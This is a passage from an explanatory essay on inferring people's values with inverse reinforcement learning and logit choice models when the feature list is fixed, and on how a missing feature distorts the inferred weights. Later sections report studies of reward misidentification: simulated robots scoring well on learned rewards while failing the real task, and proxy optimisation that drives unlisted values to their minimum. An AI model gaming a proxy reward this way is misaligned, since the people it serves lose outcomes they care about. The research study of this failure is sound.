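# Inferring human values from behaviour when the feature list is fixed in advance

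## Inferring values from choices over listed features

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of working out what someone values by finding the reward function, the rule that scores outcomes as better or worse, that would account for their behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave machine learning its first methods for this task. Economists had already spent decades on discrete-choice analysis, a closely related method that estimates what travellers and shoppers care about from the options they pick. Developers of large language models do something similar when they train a reward model, a network that scores answers, on people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

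Most of this work simplifies the problem by describing each option with a fixed list of features, which are measurable properties such as commuting time, price or distance to the car ahead. The system learns only how much weight each feature carries. If a person also cares about something that no feature represents, an unlisted value, the system has to account for that person's choices using only the listed features.

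### From options to choice probabilities

Suppose Ana and Ben are each looking for a flat, and an observer records which flat each of them picks from each of a series of pairs. The flats in a pair differ in commute and in nearness to family. The variable x is +1 if the first flat has the shorter commute and −1 if the second does, and z is +1 if the first flat is nearer to family and −1 if the second is. The observer's feature list includes commute but not nearness to family. The first flat's reward minus the second's is 1x + 2z for Ana and 1x + 0z for Ben. They care equally about the commute, but Ana cares twice as much about being near family as about the commute, while Ben does not care about being near family at all.

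The general recipe starts by turning each option a into a row of k numbers, its feature vector φ(a), with one number per feature. The reward function is in the standard case a weighted sum of those numbers:

R(a) = w₁φ₁(a) + w₂φ₂(a) + … + wₖφₖ(a)

The size of each weight w shows how important its feature is, and the sign shows whether the person wants more or less of it. Only the weights have to enter linearly, so the features can be nonlinear functions of what is measured. For example, Small (2005), in *Fundamentals of Economic Demand Modeling*, scores a way of travelling on three features: its cost divided by the traveller's wage, its travel time, and the square of its travel time.

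A choice model then links reward to behaviour. People do not pick the higher-scoring option every time, and Small's explanation is that the measured variables leave out part of what matters to the decision. He therefore adds a random term to each option's score (economists call the total its utility) and assumes that people take the option with the highest total. If the random terms are independent draws from one Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the result is the logit model:

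P(a) = exp(R(a)) / [sum of exp(R(b)) over every option b on offer]

With two options it shrinks to

P(a rather than b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(a) − R(b)]))

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) derives the two-option formula for language models in the same way. Machine-learning papers usually call it the Boltzmann or Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the first flat has the shorter commute and the second is nearer to family, so x = +1 and z = −1. Ana's reward difference is then 1 − 2 = −1, and she picks the first flat with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27.

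In a logit model, an observer cannot tell strong preferences from a small random term, because someone with doubled weights and doubled randomness would choose in the same way. Modellers therefore fix the spread of the random term by convention, and a fitted weight measures how important a feature is relative to everything the observer cannot predict. Two people who would make identical trade-offs between rent and commute can get weights of different sizes because one of them chooses more erratically.

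The other property of a logit model is that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer, so the model can mispredict choices when some options are similar. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, illustrates this with a choice between a bicycle and a pony. If people split evenly, and a second bicycle is added that differs from the first only in colour, the pony should keep about half the choices, but the logit model predicts a third. Ana and Ben see only two flats at a time, so this problem doesn't arise in their example.

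### Recovering the weights

The usual method for one-off choices is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. With a linear reward and a logit choice model, any local maximum of the likelihood is also the global maximum. The method can fail when a variable predicts the choices perfectly. Small gives the example of a sample in which everyone with a high income owns a car, so the likelihood keeps rising as the income coefficient grows without limit. The same would happen with a flat-hunter who always chose the flat with the shorter commute.

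Driving a car is harder to handle because each action changes what the driver faces next. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved this case by feature matching. A policy is a rule for acting in every situation, and its feature expectations, μ, are the average total of each feature it produces over a whole run, with later moments counting for less. Because reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w, a policy's long-run value is w · μ, and two policies with the same feature expectations are equally good under any weights. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert outscores it by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and searches again for the weights under which the expert beats every collected policy by the widest margin. Once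 this margin falls below a tolerance ε, some mixture of the collected policies performs within ε of the expert on the expert's own reward function, provided that function is a weighted sum of the listed features.

This guarantee doesn't require the learned weights to match the expert's. Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that the algorithm may never recover the true reward function. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the learned "reward function" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from every strategy found so far. That is enough for a system that only has to drive as well as its teacher, but not for someone who wants to infer Ana's values from her weights.

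Bayesian IRL takes the ambiguity as its starting point. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a four-state problem in which one and the same behaviour makes sense if the reward lies in the first, the second or the third of the states the agent keeps moving between, and they conclude that a learner should keep a probability distribution over reward functions. It starts from a prior and updates on each observed action by Bayes' rule. An action's likelihood grows exponentially with its long-run value, at a rate set by a parameter for how reliably the person picks good actions. Ramachandran and Amir give every state its own reward number. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the version for a feature list, in which the distribution runs over the weights:

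P(w | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | w) · P(w)

The same formula can combine several kinds of evidence. If a person demonstrates a task, corrects the robot's arm and ranks its attempts, and the three are independent given the weights, the learner multiplies their likelihoods. To act, the learner can use a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the best policy for the average reward function, which for a linear reward is the one with the average weights.

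All this uncertainty is about the weights of the listed features. An unlisted value has no weight, so the learner gives zero probability to its mattering, and no amount of data can change that. If the person does hold such a value, the truth lies outside the set of models the learner considers, which statisticians call misspecification. The learner still returns weights, but they may be distorted.

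### Where the lists come from

In robotics, a designer usually writes the feature list. Mehta and Losey give the example of a robot arm that attaches a leg to a chair. The features could be the arm's distance from the chair, the leg's angle and the chair's orientation, and the robot should learn to give the leg's angle a high weight and the chair's orientation a low one. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, describe any such list as a truncation, because a fully general reward function would need infinitely many features and the designer keeps only a handful. They add that this limits what the system can learn, however it combines the features. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network allows subtler trade-offs among the listed features but does not add the missing ones.

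Economists use the attributes they can measure. When McFadden set out to model urban travel in the early 1970s, he wanted details such as the number of blocks to a bus stop and the waiting time for a trip. Small points out that measurement is difficult because the model also needs the attributes of trips the traveller did not take. Estimates can come from engineering models of the transport network or from travellers themselves, though travellers may slant their reports to justify the choice they made.

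The feature list for a language model's reward function can come from the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the language model then trains to get high scores. Liu and colleagues assume that the score is a weighted sum of known features, which they call a standard assumption in research on this method. The features come from a pre-trained network with its final layer removed, which turns a question and an answer into a long row of numbers. Fitting the reward model means finding a weight for each number. Once the network's remaining layers stop changing, this list is as fixed as the roboticist's, although nobody wrote it and its entries have no names.

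### Why anyone fixes a list

The plainest reason is that a short list needs little data. Abbeel and Ng prove that, for k features, discount factor γ, tolerance ε and failure probability δ, it suffices to watch

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. The number of possible situations appears nowhere in this formula. What counts is the number of features, and doubling it slightly more than doubles the requirement. As a practical estimate the bound is very loose: for 64 features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total reward and 95 per cent confidence, it comes to about 100,000 demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's own experiment used 64 features on a grid of 16,384 squares, and a few demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert. It needed fewer still when they told it in advance which features carried any reward.

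Bobu and colleagues explain why a feature list lets a robot learn from fewer demonstrations by looking at methods that learn a reward directly from raw sensor readings. If a person shows a robot how to carry a cup around a laptop, she may want the cup kept away from the laptop, but she may also want it upright or prefer curved paths. A flexible network can fit any of these explanations, and it takes many varied demonstrations to rule out the wrong ones. A robot that already has "distance from the laptop" as a feature has far fewer explanations to choose from. The advantage holds only if the list is a good one, and Bobu and colleagues think an exhaustive list is impossible for most real tasks.

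Weights on listed features can also be easy to interpret. For example, dividing the weight on a minute of travel by the weight on a dollar of fare gives the amount a traveller would pay to save a minute. The arbitrary scale of the random term cancels out of that ratio. A single weight is easier to misread. Bierlaire, in *Logit with multiple alternatives*, points out that measuring travel time in hours instead of minutes multiplies its weight by 60 without changing the model's predictions. Language-model features mostly lack this benefit, since a reader can't learn what people value from a weight on the 2,000th output of a hidden layer.

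A fixed list also lets a model score options that nobody has yet chosen. The best-known trial is McFadden's forecast for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, made before it opened. His team surveyed travellers, fitted a logit model to their existing trips, and predicted that BART would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips. The official forecast was about 15 per cent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that his team's forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons, because they had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how much they would use buses once BART was running. The close match was therefore partly luck, but the method still did much better than the official one.

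This kind of transfer is also why some AI alignment researchers want a reward function. *What is ambitious value learning?* contrasts learning a reward function with imitation, which at best matches human performance. A system that maximised a correct account of what people care about could achieve more for them than they could themselves. The essay assumes unlimited data and computing power to set aside practical problems, including the problem that a learned reward function may stop being valid in unfamiliar situations.

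### Three kinds of sameness

People who complain that a fixed feature list treats everyone as the same conflate three assumptions: that everyone gives the features the same weights, that the list covers what each person cares about, and that each feature means the same thing to everyone.

Many models do assume that everyone has the same weights. A pooled model fits one set of weights to the choices of many people. Liu and colleagues do this for language models, and let people differ only in a rationality number that depends on facts such as their age or gender. A person with a high number reliably prefers the answer with the higher reward, while a person with a number below zero tends to prefer the one with the lower reward. Somebody who consistently liked what the others disliked would therefore look contrary or inexpert, because the model can't represent a difference in values. Liu and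 colleagues chose this deliberately because they wanted one reward model for everybody, and they cite other researchers who fit separate ones.

Sharing a list does not require it. McFadden's survey already contains a model in which everyone's reward function draws on one list of attributes while the weights vary across the population, an idea that later became the mixed logit. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator gives a small demonstration. It had 15 features, five for the car's lane position and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane, and one of the two researchers drove it for two minutes in each of five styles. The same 15 features were enough for the algorithm to imitate every style, courteous or murderous. These are some of the weights behind the learned policies:

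| Driving style | Collision | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | −0.106 | −0.039 | 0.093 | 0.008 |
| Off-road on the right, returning to hit cars | 0.108 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
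| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.009 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

The collision weight changes sign between the careful and aggressive driving styles, as one would hope. Abbeel and Ng's theory does not guarantee that any of these weights is right, and one researcher acted out all five styles. Still, the results show that the same feature list can represent opposite values, as long as each driver gets individual weights.

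It is a separate assumption that a listed feature means the same thing to everyone. Small points out that travellers' perceptions of a trip may differ from the measures planners use, even for trips they make regularly. McFadden observes that people respond more strongly to a parking charge than to the depreciation of their car, although an accountant would enter both under cost. The gap can be much wider for a value such as fairness, because two people may weigh fairness equally and disagree about which outcomes are fair. A value's grounding is the rule that determines how far an outcome realises it, and the same list of values can be grounded in different ways. Small's formulas allow for this to a limited extent, since they use an option's attributes as they apply to the particular person. For example, dividing a fare by the traveller's wage gives the same ticket a different value for people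 with different wages.

Fixing one list for everybody means only that everybody has the same list. Ana and Ben could still give the commute different weights, and even have different ideas of what makes a commute short. Although the list treats them identically, it leaves out something that only Ana cares about, so the observer has nowhere to record what she feels about her family. Later sections discuss the three assumptions in turn, beginning with the list.

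## How a missing feature distorts the inferred weights

Ana and Ben both give the commute a weight of 1, but an observer who fits a logit model on commute alone can reliably recover that weight only for Ben. The weight inferred for Ana depends on where her family lives, because that determines how often the flat with the shorter commute is also nearer to them.

### Ana's commute weight in three towns

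σ(d) is the logit probability of picking an option whose reward is higher by d. When the flat with the shorter commute is also nearer to Ana's family, its reward is higher by 1 + 2 = 3, and she picks it with probability σ(3) = 0.953. When it is farther from them, the probability drops to σ(1 − 2) = σ(−1) = 0.269. The observer can't tell these two kinds of pair apart and sees only how often Ana picks the shorter commute. That frequency, p, is an average of 0.953 and 0.269, weighted by how common each kind of pair is. The maximum-likelihood weight w satisfies σ(w) = p, so w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

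Here is the calculation for three towns that differ only in where Ana's family lives:

| Where the family lives | Pairs in which the shorter commute is also nearer family | How often Ana picks the shorter commute | Inferred commute weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| In no particular direction from the office | 50% | 0.5 × 0.953 + 0.5 × 0.269 = 0.611 | ln(0.611 / 0.389) = 0.45 |
| Near the office | 90% | 0.9 × 0.953 + 0.1 × 0.269 = 0.884 | ln(0.884 / 0.116) = 2.03 |
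| Across town from the office | 10% | 0.1 × 0.953 + 0.9 × 0.269 = 0.337 | ln(0.337 / 0.663) = −0.68 |

Ana's true commute weight is 1 in every row. If her family's location has nothing to do with the office, the observer infers less than half of that. If her family lives near the office, the observer mistakes her preference for living near them for a preference about the commute, and infers twice the true weight. If they live across town, she keeps accepting long commutes to be near them, and the observer concludes that she likes commuting. These figures assume an unlimited number of recorded choices, so watching her for longer wouldn't help.

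For Ben, the flat with the shorter commute is better by 1 wherever his family lives, so he picks it with probability σ(1) = 0.731. His inferred weight is therefore ln(0.731 / 0.269) = 1.00 in all three towns.

A fixed list can therefore make people seem to differ when they don't. Ana and Ben care equally about commuting, yet depending on the town, she seems to care half as much as he does, to care twice as much, or to want a longer commute. If she moved to another town, she would seem to have changed her mind about commuting. The list can also hide a real difference. When the shorter commute is nearer family in about 68 per cent of pairs, Ana's inferred weight on commuting is 1.0, so the observer can't tell her from Ben, even though she cares how far away her family is and he doesn't.

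In each town, the fitted model reproduces exactly how often Ana takes the shorter commute, so the observer would need another kind of evidence to notice that a feature is missing.

### Why an unrelated feature still shrinks the weight

Part of this problem also arises in linear regression. Suppose Ana rated how much better the first flat was on a numerical scale, and the observer fitted a straight line to her ratings with commute as the only variable. The slope would be 1 + 2r, where r is the correlation between x and z. If r is 0 when the family lives in no particular direction, 0.8 when they live near the office and −0.8 when they live across town, the slopes are 1, 2.6 and −0.6 respectively. Omitting a correlated feature would therefore mislead this observer too, and could even reverse the sign. But when the correlation is zero, the observer gets the right slope, because Ana's feelings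 about her family scatter her ratings around the line without changing its slope.

A logit model has no such protection, because choices don't come in units. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, sets out the reason, following an argument that the economists Yatchew and Griliches made in 1985. An omitted feature becomes part of the random term and makes it more variable. But the model holds that term's variance at π²/3, about 3.29, so the only way to represent a less predictable chooser is to make the weights smaller. If the omitted feature z has weight v and is unrelated to the listed features, the added variance multiplies every remaining weight by

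1 / √(1 + v² · var(z) / 3.29)

For Ana, v is 2 and var(z) is 1, so the factor is 0.67. An observer would think she has the same tastes as Ben but chooses more erratically.

The formula explains only part of the fall from 1 to 0.45. The rest comes from the distribution of the omitted variable. The logit model assumes that the random term's distribution has a single smooth hump, but Ana's family always adds or subtracts exactly 2. Cramer measured this second effect by simulating 100 samples of 3,000 choices each, with a true weight of 1 and an omitted variable for which the formula predicts a fitted weight of 0.70. The fitted weight averaged 0.66 when the omitted variable followed a normal distribution and 0.61 when it took only two values. Ana's case is more extreme than either, because her family always outweighs her commute and the commute seldom tips the decision.

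Developers often have one language model judge which of two answers is better. Some statistical models of these judgements give each judge its own sensitivity, meaning a weight on the quality of the answers. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examines judges that also tend to favour whichever answer they see first. If the statistical model leaves out display position, it underestimates how sensitive those judges are to quality, even when each pair appears equally often in both orders. For answers of nearly equal quality, the paper's formula puts the estimated weight at about 1 − D² times the true weight, where D is the judge's chance of picking the first of two equally good answers minus its chance of picking the second. A judge that picks the first one 90 per cent of the time has a D of 0.8, so its estimated weight is only about 36 per cent of the true weight.

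Ana's case has the same structure, with commute in place of quality and nearness to family in place of position. Between two flats with equal commutes, she would pick the one nearer her family 88 per cent of the time, so D is 0.76. The formula then predicts a weight of 0.42, close to the 0.45 in the table.

Liu, Liu and colleagues checked the formula on real judgments by estimating each judge's position preference on one set of questions and its sensitivity on another. Of the 15 judges for which they could compute a ratio, 14 looked more sensitive once the model included position, and the size of the change closely followed the formula. The sensitivity of one judge, Llama-4-Scout, rose from 0.36 to 0.67. In another dataset, including position moved a judge from 19th of 20 for sensitivity to 15th, so a developer who discarded the three least sensitive judges would have discarded it because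 the model left out position. Nobody knows the true sensitivities of real judges, so this check alone can't show that the new estimates are more accurate. But including position also improved the model's predictions of new judgments on all four datasets, and in simulations with known sensitivities it made the estimates much more accurate.

### What the shrinkage leaves intact

Cramer thinks the shrinkage does little practical harm, because it leaves a feature's average effect on choice probabilities intact. In the town where Ana's family lives in no particular direction, the model with commute alone predicts that switching a flat from the longer commute to the shorter one raises her chance of picking it from 0.389 to 0.611, or 22 percentage points. A model that also included nearness to family would give the same average. The chance would rise from 0.731 to 0.953 for a flat nearer her family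 and from 0.047 to 0.269 for one farther away, 22 points each time. The commute-only model's weight is too small, but its predicted probabilities are also too close to one half, where a given weight changes them most, so the two errors cancel.

That exact match depends on how simple Ana's example is. For the probit model, which is similar to logit but has a normally distributed random term, the econometrician Jeffrey Wooldridge proved that the average effect stays the same if the omitted variable is also normally distributed. No such proof exists for logit, so Cramer relied on his simulations. The average effect was 0.129 whether a normally distributed variable was included or omitted, and 0.121 whether a two-valued variable was included or omitted, although omitting the two-valued one lowered the weight by about 40 per cent.

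He adds that the relative sizes of the weights also stay about the same. If the observer had also recorded rent, and rent was also unrelated to where Ana's family lives, the weights on rent and commute would shrink by roughly the same factor. The observer's estimate of how much extra rent she would pay for a shorter commute would still be about right. So for a letting agent or anyone else predicting choices among similar flats in the same town, leaving out an unrelated feature makes predictions less accurate but introduces no systematic error about the commute.

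The weights can mislead someone who reads them as values. Norton (2012), in *Log Odds and Ends*, warns that a logit coefficient depends on which other variables the model includes, which makes comparing coefficients across studies difficult or impossible. Comparing people is difficult for the same reason, since they may differ in what the list leaves out. Average effects don't solve this problem. Suppose a shorter commute raises Ben's chance of picking a flat by 46 percentage points and Ana's by 22. Both figures describe behaviour correctly, but Ana's is lower because she usually has a stronger reason to decide the other way. A housing officer who gave her the longer commute on the grounds that she minded it less would be making a mistake.

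Comparing ratios of weights is safer. If Ana and Ben would pay the same extra rent to cut ten minutes from their commutes, their ratios will still be roughly equal after the shrinkage. This holds only if the unlisted value is unrelated to both rent and commute.

Inferred weights can also mispredict choices between new options. The observer who watched Ana in the town where her family lives near the office inferred a weight of 2.03. If she moves to the town where they live across town from it, that observer will expect her to pick the shorter commute 88 per cent of the time, but she will do so 34 per cent of the time. The observer in the unrelated case, who inferred a weight of 0.45, also mispredicts some choices. If Ana chooses between two flats equally near to her family, she will take the shorter commute 73 per cent of the time, as Ben would, but this observer predicts 61 per cent. The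 average effect carries over to new options only if the missing feature varies as it did when the observer collected the data.

### Quality and price in the television market

In real data, missing features are often correlated with listed ones for a reason. For example, sellers charge more for better products, so if an economist records price but not quality, buyers will seem undeterred by high prices.

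Petrin and Train (2009), in *A Control Function Approach to Endogeneity in Consumer Choice Models*, show how badly a missing feature can distort the inferred weights. They studied how 11,810 American households in 172 local markets chose between an aerial, basic or extended cable, premium cable and a satellite dish. Their model included price and attributes such as the number of channels, but not programme quality, which they expected to rise with price.

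Before any correction, the fitted weight on price was −0.0202 for the lowest of five income groups and −0.0053 for the next. It was positive for the top three groups, which made up most of the households, as though people preferred to pay more for the same service. The weight on the number of cable channels also had the wrong sign. After the correction, the price weight was negative for every group, and for the lowest income group it was −0.10, almost five times as large as before. The richest households responded to price about 30 per cent less than the poorest, and the weight on the number of channels became positive.

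The correction, called a control function, has two steps. The first is a regression that predicts each cable package's price from its recorded attributes and at least one instrument, a variable that affects the price but that buyers don't care about in itself. If a package costs more than the regression predicts, it probably has something attractive that the economist failed to record. The second step therefore adds the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted price, to the choice model as an extra feature. The weight on price then reflects only the price variation unrelated to the missing quality. In Petrin and Train's results the residual got a positive weight, as it should if it stands for something people like.

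The method depends on a valid instrument. Petrin and Train used the average price that the same cable company charged in other markets, assuming that the company's costs are similar everywhere while local demand is not. This assumption fails if, for example, a national advertising campaign raises both demand and prices in all the company's markets. Petrin and Train acknowledge that instruments of this kind are controversial. When they used the demographic make-up of each market instead, the estimated price response rose, as one would expect if the original instrument partly reflected demand. The method also requires that the missing quality affect the price in a way that can be recovered. This is plausible if companies add a margin to their costs, but less certain for a monopolist, who sets prices according to demand, because a simple residual may then capture only part of the connection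 between the missing quality and the price.

Nobody knows the households' true price weights, so the main evidence for the correction is that its results make sense. An older method, which infers the weights from market shares, gave −0.092 for the lowest income group, reassuringly close to the corrected estimate. But both methods used much the same instruments, so a bad instrument could have biased both results.

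A comparable correction for Ana would need something like a new railway line that shortens some commutes regardless of where her family lives. The correction would account for the correlation between commute and family, and so fix the wrong sign. It would not reveal that she cares about her family, because the residual stands in for whatever is missing without identifying it. It also would not undo all of the shrinkage, because any part of the missing feature that the residual doesn't capture stays in the random term.

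A missing feature can also distort a language model's reward model. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that the person who types a question often also picks the better of two answers, so what people want from an answer may be correlated with what they ask. In the paper's case study, people judge answers to one set of prompts for helpfulness and answers to another for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both could easily attribute an effect of the judge's objective to the prompt.

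### Rewards that predict well and fail when optimised

A system that acts on a learned reward function tends to move towards options unlike those in its data, where a distorted weight does the most harm. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ran an early systematic test with simulated robots that had to reach a target, feed a person or scratch an itch. They used a known reward function to generate preferences between pairs of robot movements, trained a neural network on up to 52,326 of these comparisons, and then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

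On the reaching task, the learned reward function predicted 96.6 per cent of held-out preferences correctly, but the robot trained on it reached the target only 10 per cent of the time, against 83 per cent for a robot trained on the true reward. It had learned to fold its arm and spin, because fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data. On the itch-scratching task, the learned reward function predicted 92.8 per cent of preferences correctly, but the robot trained on it succeeded 1 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for the one trained on the true reward. The learned reward function also scored the failed behaviour above the successful behaviour, so the robots had done well at what they were trained to do. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification.

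The networks in those runs had every relevant feature, but they also relied on irrelevant ones or combined the relevant ones badly. A separate experiment on the feeding task removed a feature by hiding the food from the reward function. The robot's success rate fell from 97 per cent to 4 per cent, because it brought the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilled the food. As with Ana's commute, the remaining features were given weight that belonged to the missing one. The network put too much weight on the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, and some on a joint angle and on arm movements that had nothing to do with the true reward.

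A robot that also could not see the food, but was trained on the true reward, fed the person 99 per cent of the time. So a robot could do the task well without the missing information, and needed it only to learn from the preferences what the task was.

These experiments used artificial preferences, small networks and three simulated tasks, but later work has run into the same difficulty. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) starts from the observation that a choice between two options shows little about which of their properties mattered. If a person picks a small red box over a large blue one only because of its size, a robot may learn that colour mattered. In the paper's experiments, there was much less of this confusion when people gave a reason for each choice.

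Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested simulated robots that plan by trying out many possible movements and favouring those that a learned reward function scores highly. In one task, the robot had to open a drawer. One of the two researchers compared 300 pairs of video clips to train the reward function, which then predicted held-out preferences with 97 per cent accuracy. When the robot searched hard for high-scoring movements, it failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs, while a robot that imitated earlier demonstrations opened it every time. The searching robot's true performance was 76 per cent below the imitator's.

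The experiments do not show that a missing feature was to blame. In the drawer task, the trouble seems to have come from 55 pairs of movements that the researcher couldn't tell apart, because the robot had to choose the better of two nearly equal movements. Harder search did not always hurt either, since it helped in a task where the robot had to open a window. But the results do undermine the use of prediction accuracy as evidence that a learned reward function is right. Another reward function for the drawer task, trained on 500 computer-generated labels, predicted held-out preferences with 88 per cent accuracy, yet its scores for the movements the planner was considering had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true rewards.

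Spending half of the 500 labels on the planner's own attempts helped most, raising its true score on the drawer task from 504 to 834. An observer could try the same with Ana by showing her flats outside the town where her family lives near the office. If commute and nearness to family were unrelated in the new pairs, those pairs would give a commute weight of 0.45, which at least has the right sign. To get a weight of 1, the observer would need pairs of flats equally near to her family, and someone who doesn't know that her family matters has no reason to pick those.

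## What is lost when a system acts on an incomplete list

A wrong estimate of how much Ana minds commuting does her no harm until someone acts on it. Suppose a letting service picks one flat from each pair on her behalf, using only the commute weight it has inferred. If the weight is positive, it always takes the flat with the shorter commute, and if the weight is negative, it always takes the other one. Whenever it takes the worse flat, Ana loses the difference in reward between the two. That difference is 3 if the flat with the shorter commute is also nearer her family and 1 if it is farther away. Her average loss per choice in the three towns is:

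| What the service does | Family in no particular direction | Family near the office | Family across town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the shorter commute | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Always takes the longer commute | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 |

In the town where her family lives far from the office, the service infers a commute weight of −0.68 and picks the flat with the longer commute, and she loses 0.3 per choice. She would lose 0.9 if the service knew her true commute weight of 1 but nothing about her family. The wrong weight serves her better there because a long commute usually means a flat near her family. But if she moved to the town where her family lives near the office and the service kept the old weight, she would lose 2.7 per choice, almost twice the 1.4 she would lose if it chose at random.

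Ben loses nothing in any of the towns, because the commute is all he cares about.

### The most that a person can lose

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, put an upper limit on this kind of loss. Their learner imitates a teacher by matching feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. The teacher observes the true feature vector φ(s) of each state s, but the learner observes only Aφ(s), for some matrix A. In the simplest case, A keeps some features and drops the rest, though it can also combine several features into one. The learner cannot detect a difference v between two feature vectors if Av = 0.

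Let w* be the teacher's true weights, scaled so that the whole vector has length 1. The teaching risk is

ρ(A; w*) = the largest value of w* · v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

This is the length of the projection of w* onto the directions the learner cannot observe. It is 0 if the reward does not depend on differences along those directions, and 1 if it depends only on them.

If the learner matches the teacher's feature expectations perfectly as far as it can see, its true long-run reward differs from the teacher's by at most ρ times the distance between their full feature expectations. If it matches them only to within ε, the bound becomes

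gap < ε / σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · diam μ(Π)

Here σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches any direction orthogonal to the invisible ones, and diam μ(Π) is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. More demonstrations can shrink the first term but do not affect the second.

Ana's weights on commute and nearness to family are (1, 2), a vector of length √5. With only commute on the list, the invisible direction is nearness to family, so her teaching risk is 2/√5, or about 0.89. Ben's weights are (1, 0), so his risk is 0. The list therefore guarantees a good result for Ben but very little for Ana. Her risk is the same in all three towns because it depends only on the list and her weights. Her actual loss also depends on which flats are on offer.

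Comparing these numbers between people requires care, because scaling the weights to length 1 removes any information about how much a person has at stake overall. The risk also depends on units. If the observer measured nearness to family in a unit ten times as large, that feature's weight would be ten times as large, and Ana's risk would rise to 0.999. The bound would still hold, since distances along that feature would shrink to match, but the risk by itself would look worse.

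Haug and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a row of five cells, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. An agent starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at each step. The best policy is to go right and then move back and forth between the last two cells, and the worst is to go left and do the same between the first two. The learner can see only whether the agent is in the middle cell. Both policies visit that cell equally often, so the learner could end up with the worst possible policy even if its teacher is perfect. The teaching risk is 1, because the only visible cell is worth 0.

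A teacher who knew this would get a better worst-case result by demonstrating a mediocre policy. If she moved back and forth between the third and fourth cells, the only other deterministic policy that would look the same is moving between the second and third, which is far less harmful.

Haug and colleagues also prove that when the teaching risk is above zero, the best policy under the true reward function is not the best policy under any reward function the learner can express. A person who acted perfectly on an unlisted value would therefore seem to the learner to be making mistakes. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has no corners, which is not strictly true of a problem with finitely many states.

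### Choosing the next feature

If demonstrations can't lower the teaching risk, the teacher has to change what the learner sees. In Haug and colleagues' scheme, teaching a feature adds a row to A, which could mean fitting a sensor to a car or telling a human learner about something she had overlooked. A teacher who could teach any feature could simply teach the true reward function, so Haug and colleagues limit her to a fixed set. In each round of their greedy algorithm, the teacher adds whichever feature lowers the teaching risk most, and the learner trains a new policy to match the demonstrations as it now sees them. For Ana, adding nearness to family would lower the risk to 0 in one round.

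Haug and colleagues ran experiments on grids in which each two-by-two block of squares was one feature. On a grid with 100 features, they gave learners random matrices of every size. The learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, as the theory predicts. But the bound is very conservative, because many learners did well despite a high risk, especially when later rewards counted for nearly as much as early ones. In that case, a learner needs to find only one good place, even if it is far away.

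On smaller grids with a few very good and very bad blocks, the algorithm usually taught one of those blocks first. Haug and colleagues also compared it with two other ways of choosing from 70 random features, averaging the results over 100 grids. It did much better than choosing at random and slightly worse than simulating the learner's training with each remaining feature and picking the one that gave the best performance. The simulation method was far slower, though, and it requires the teacher to know how the learner learns.

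All of this assumes the teacher knows the true weights and exactly what the learner can see. A designer trying to serve Ana knows neither, and would have to find out from her that a feature was missing.

### When optimisation makes things worse than before

The teaching risk bounds the loss of a learner that imitates. A system that maximises its listed features may do more damage, because it can take resources away from everything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, using a world described by L features, which they call attributes. A person's utility rises with each of the L features, but the robot is given a proxy, a substitute reward function that refers to only J of them. Raising any feature uses up some of a shared, limited resource, which restricts the possible combinations. Each feature also has a minimum value.

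If the robot's optimisation converges, every feature missing from the list ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to increase a listed feature, and score higher.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which stands for limited attention and screen space. The designers list only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1 each, the other two start at 7 each, and the system raises the listed pair in step:

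| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
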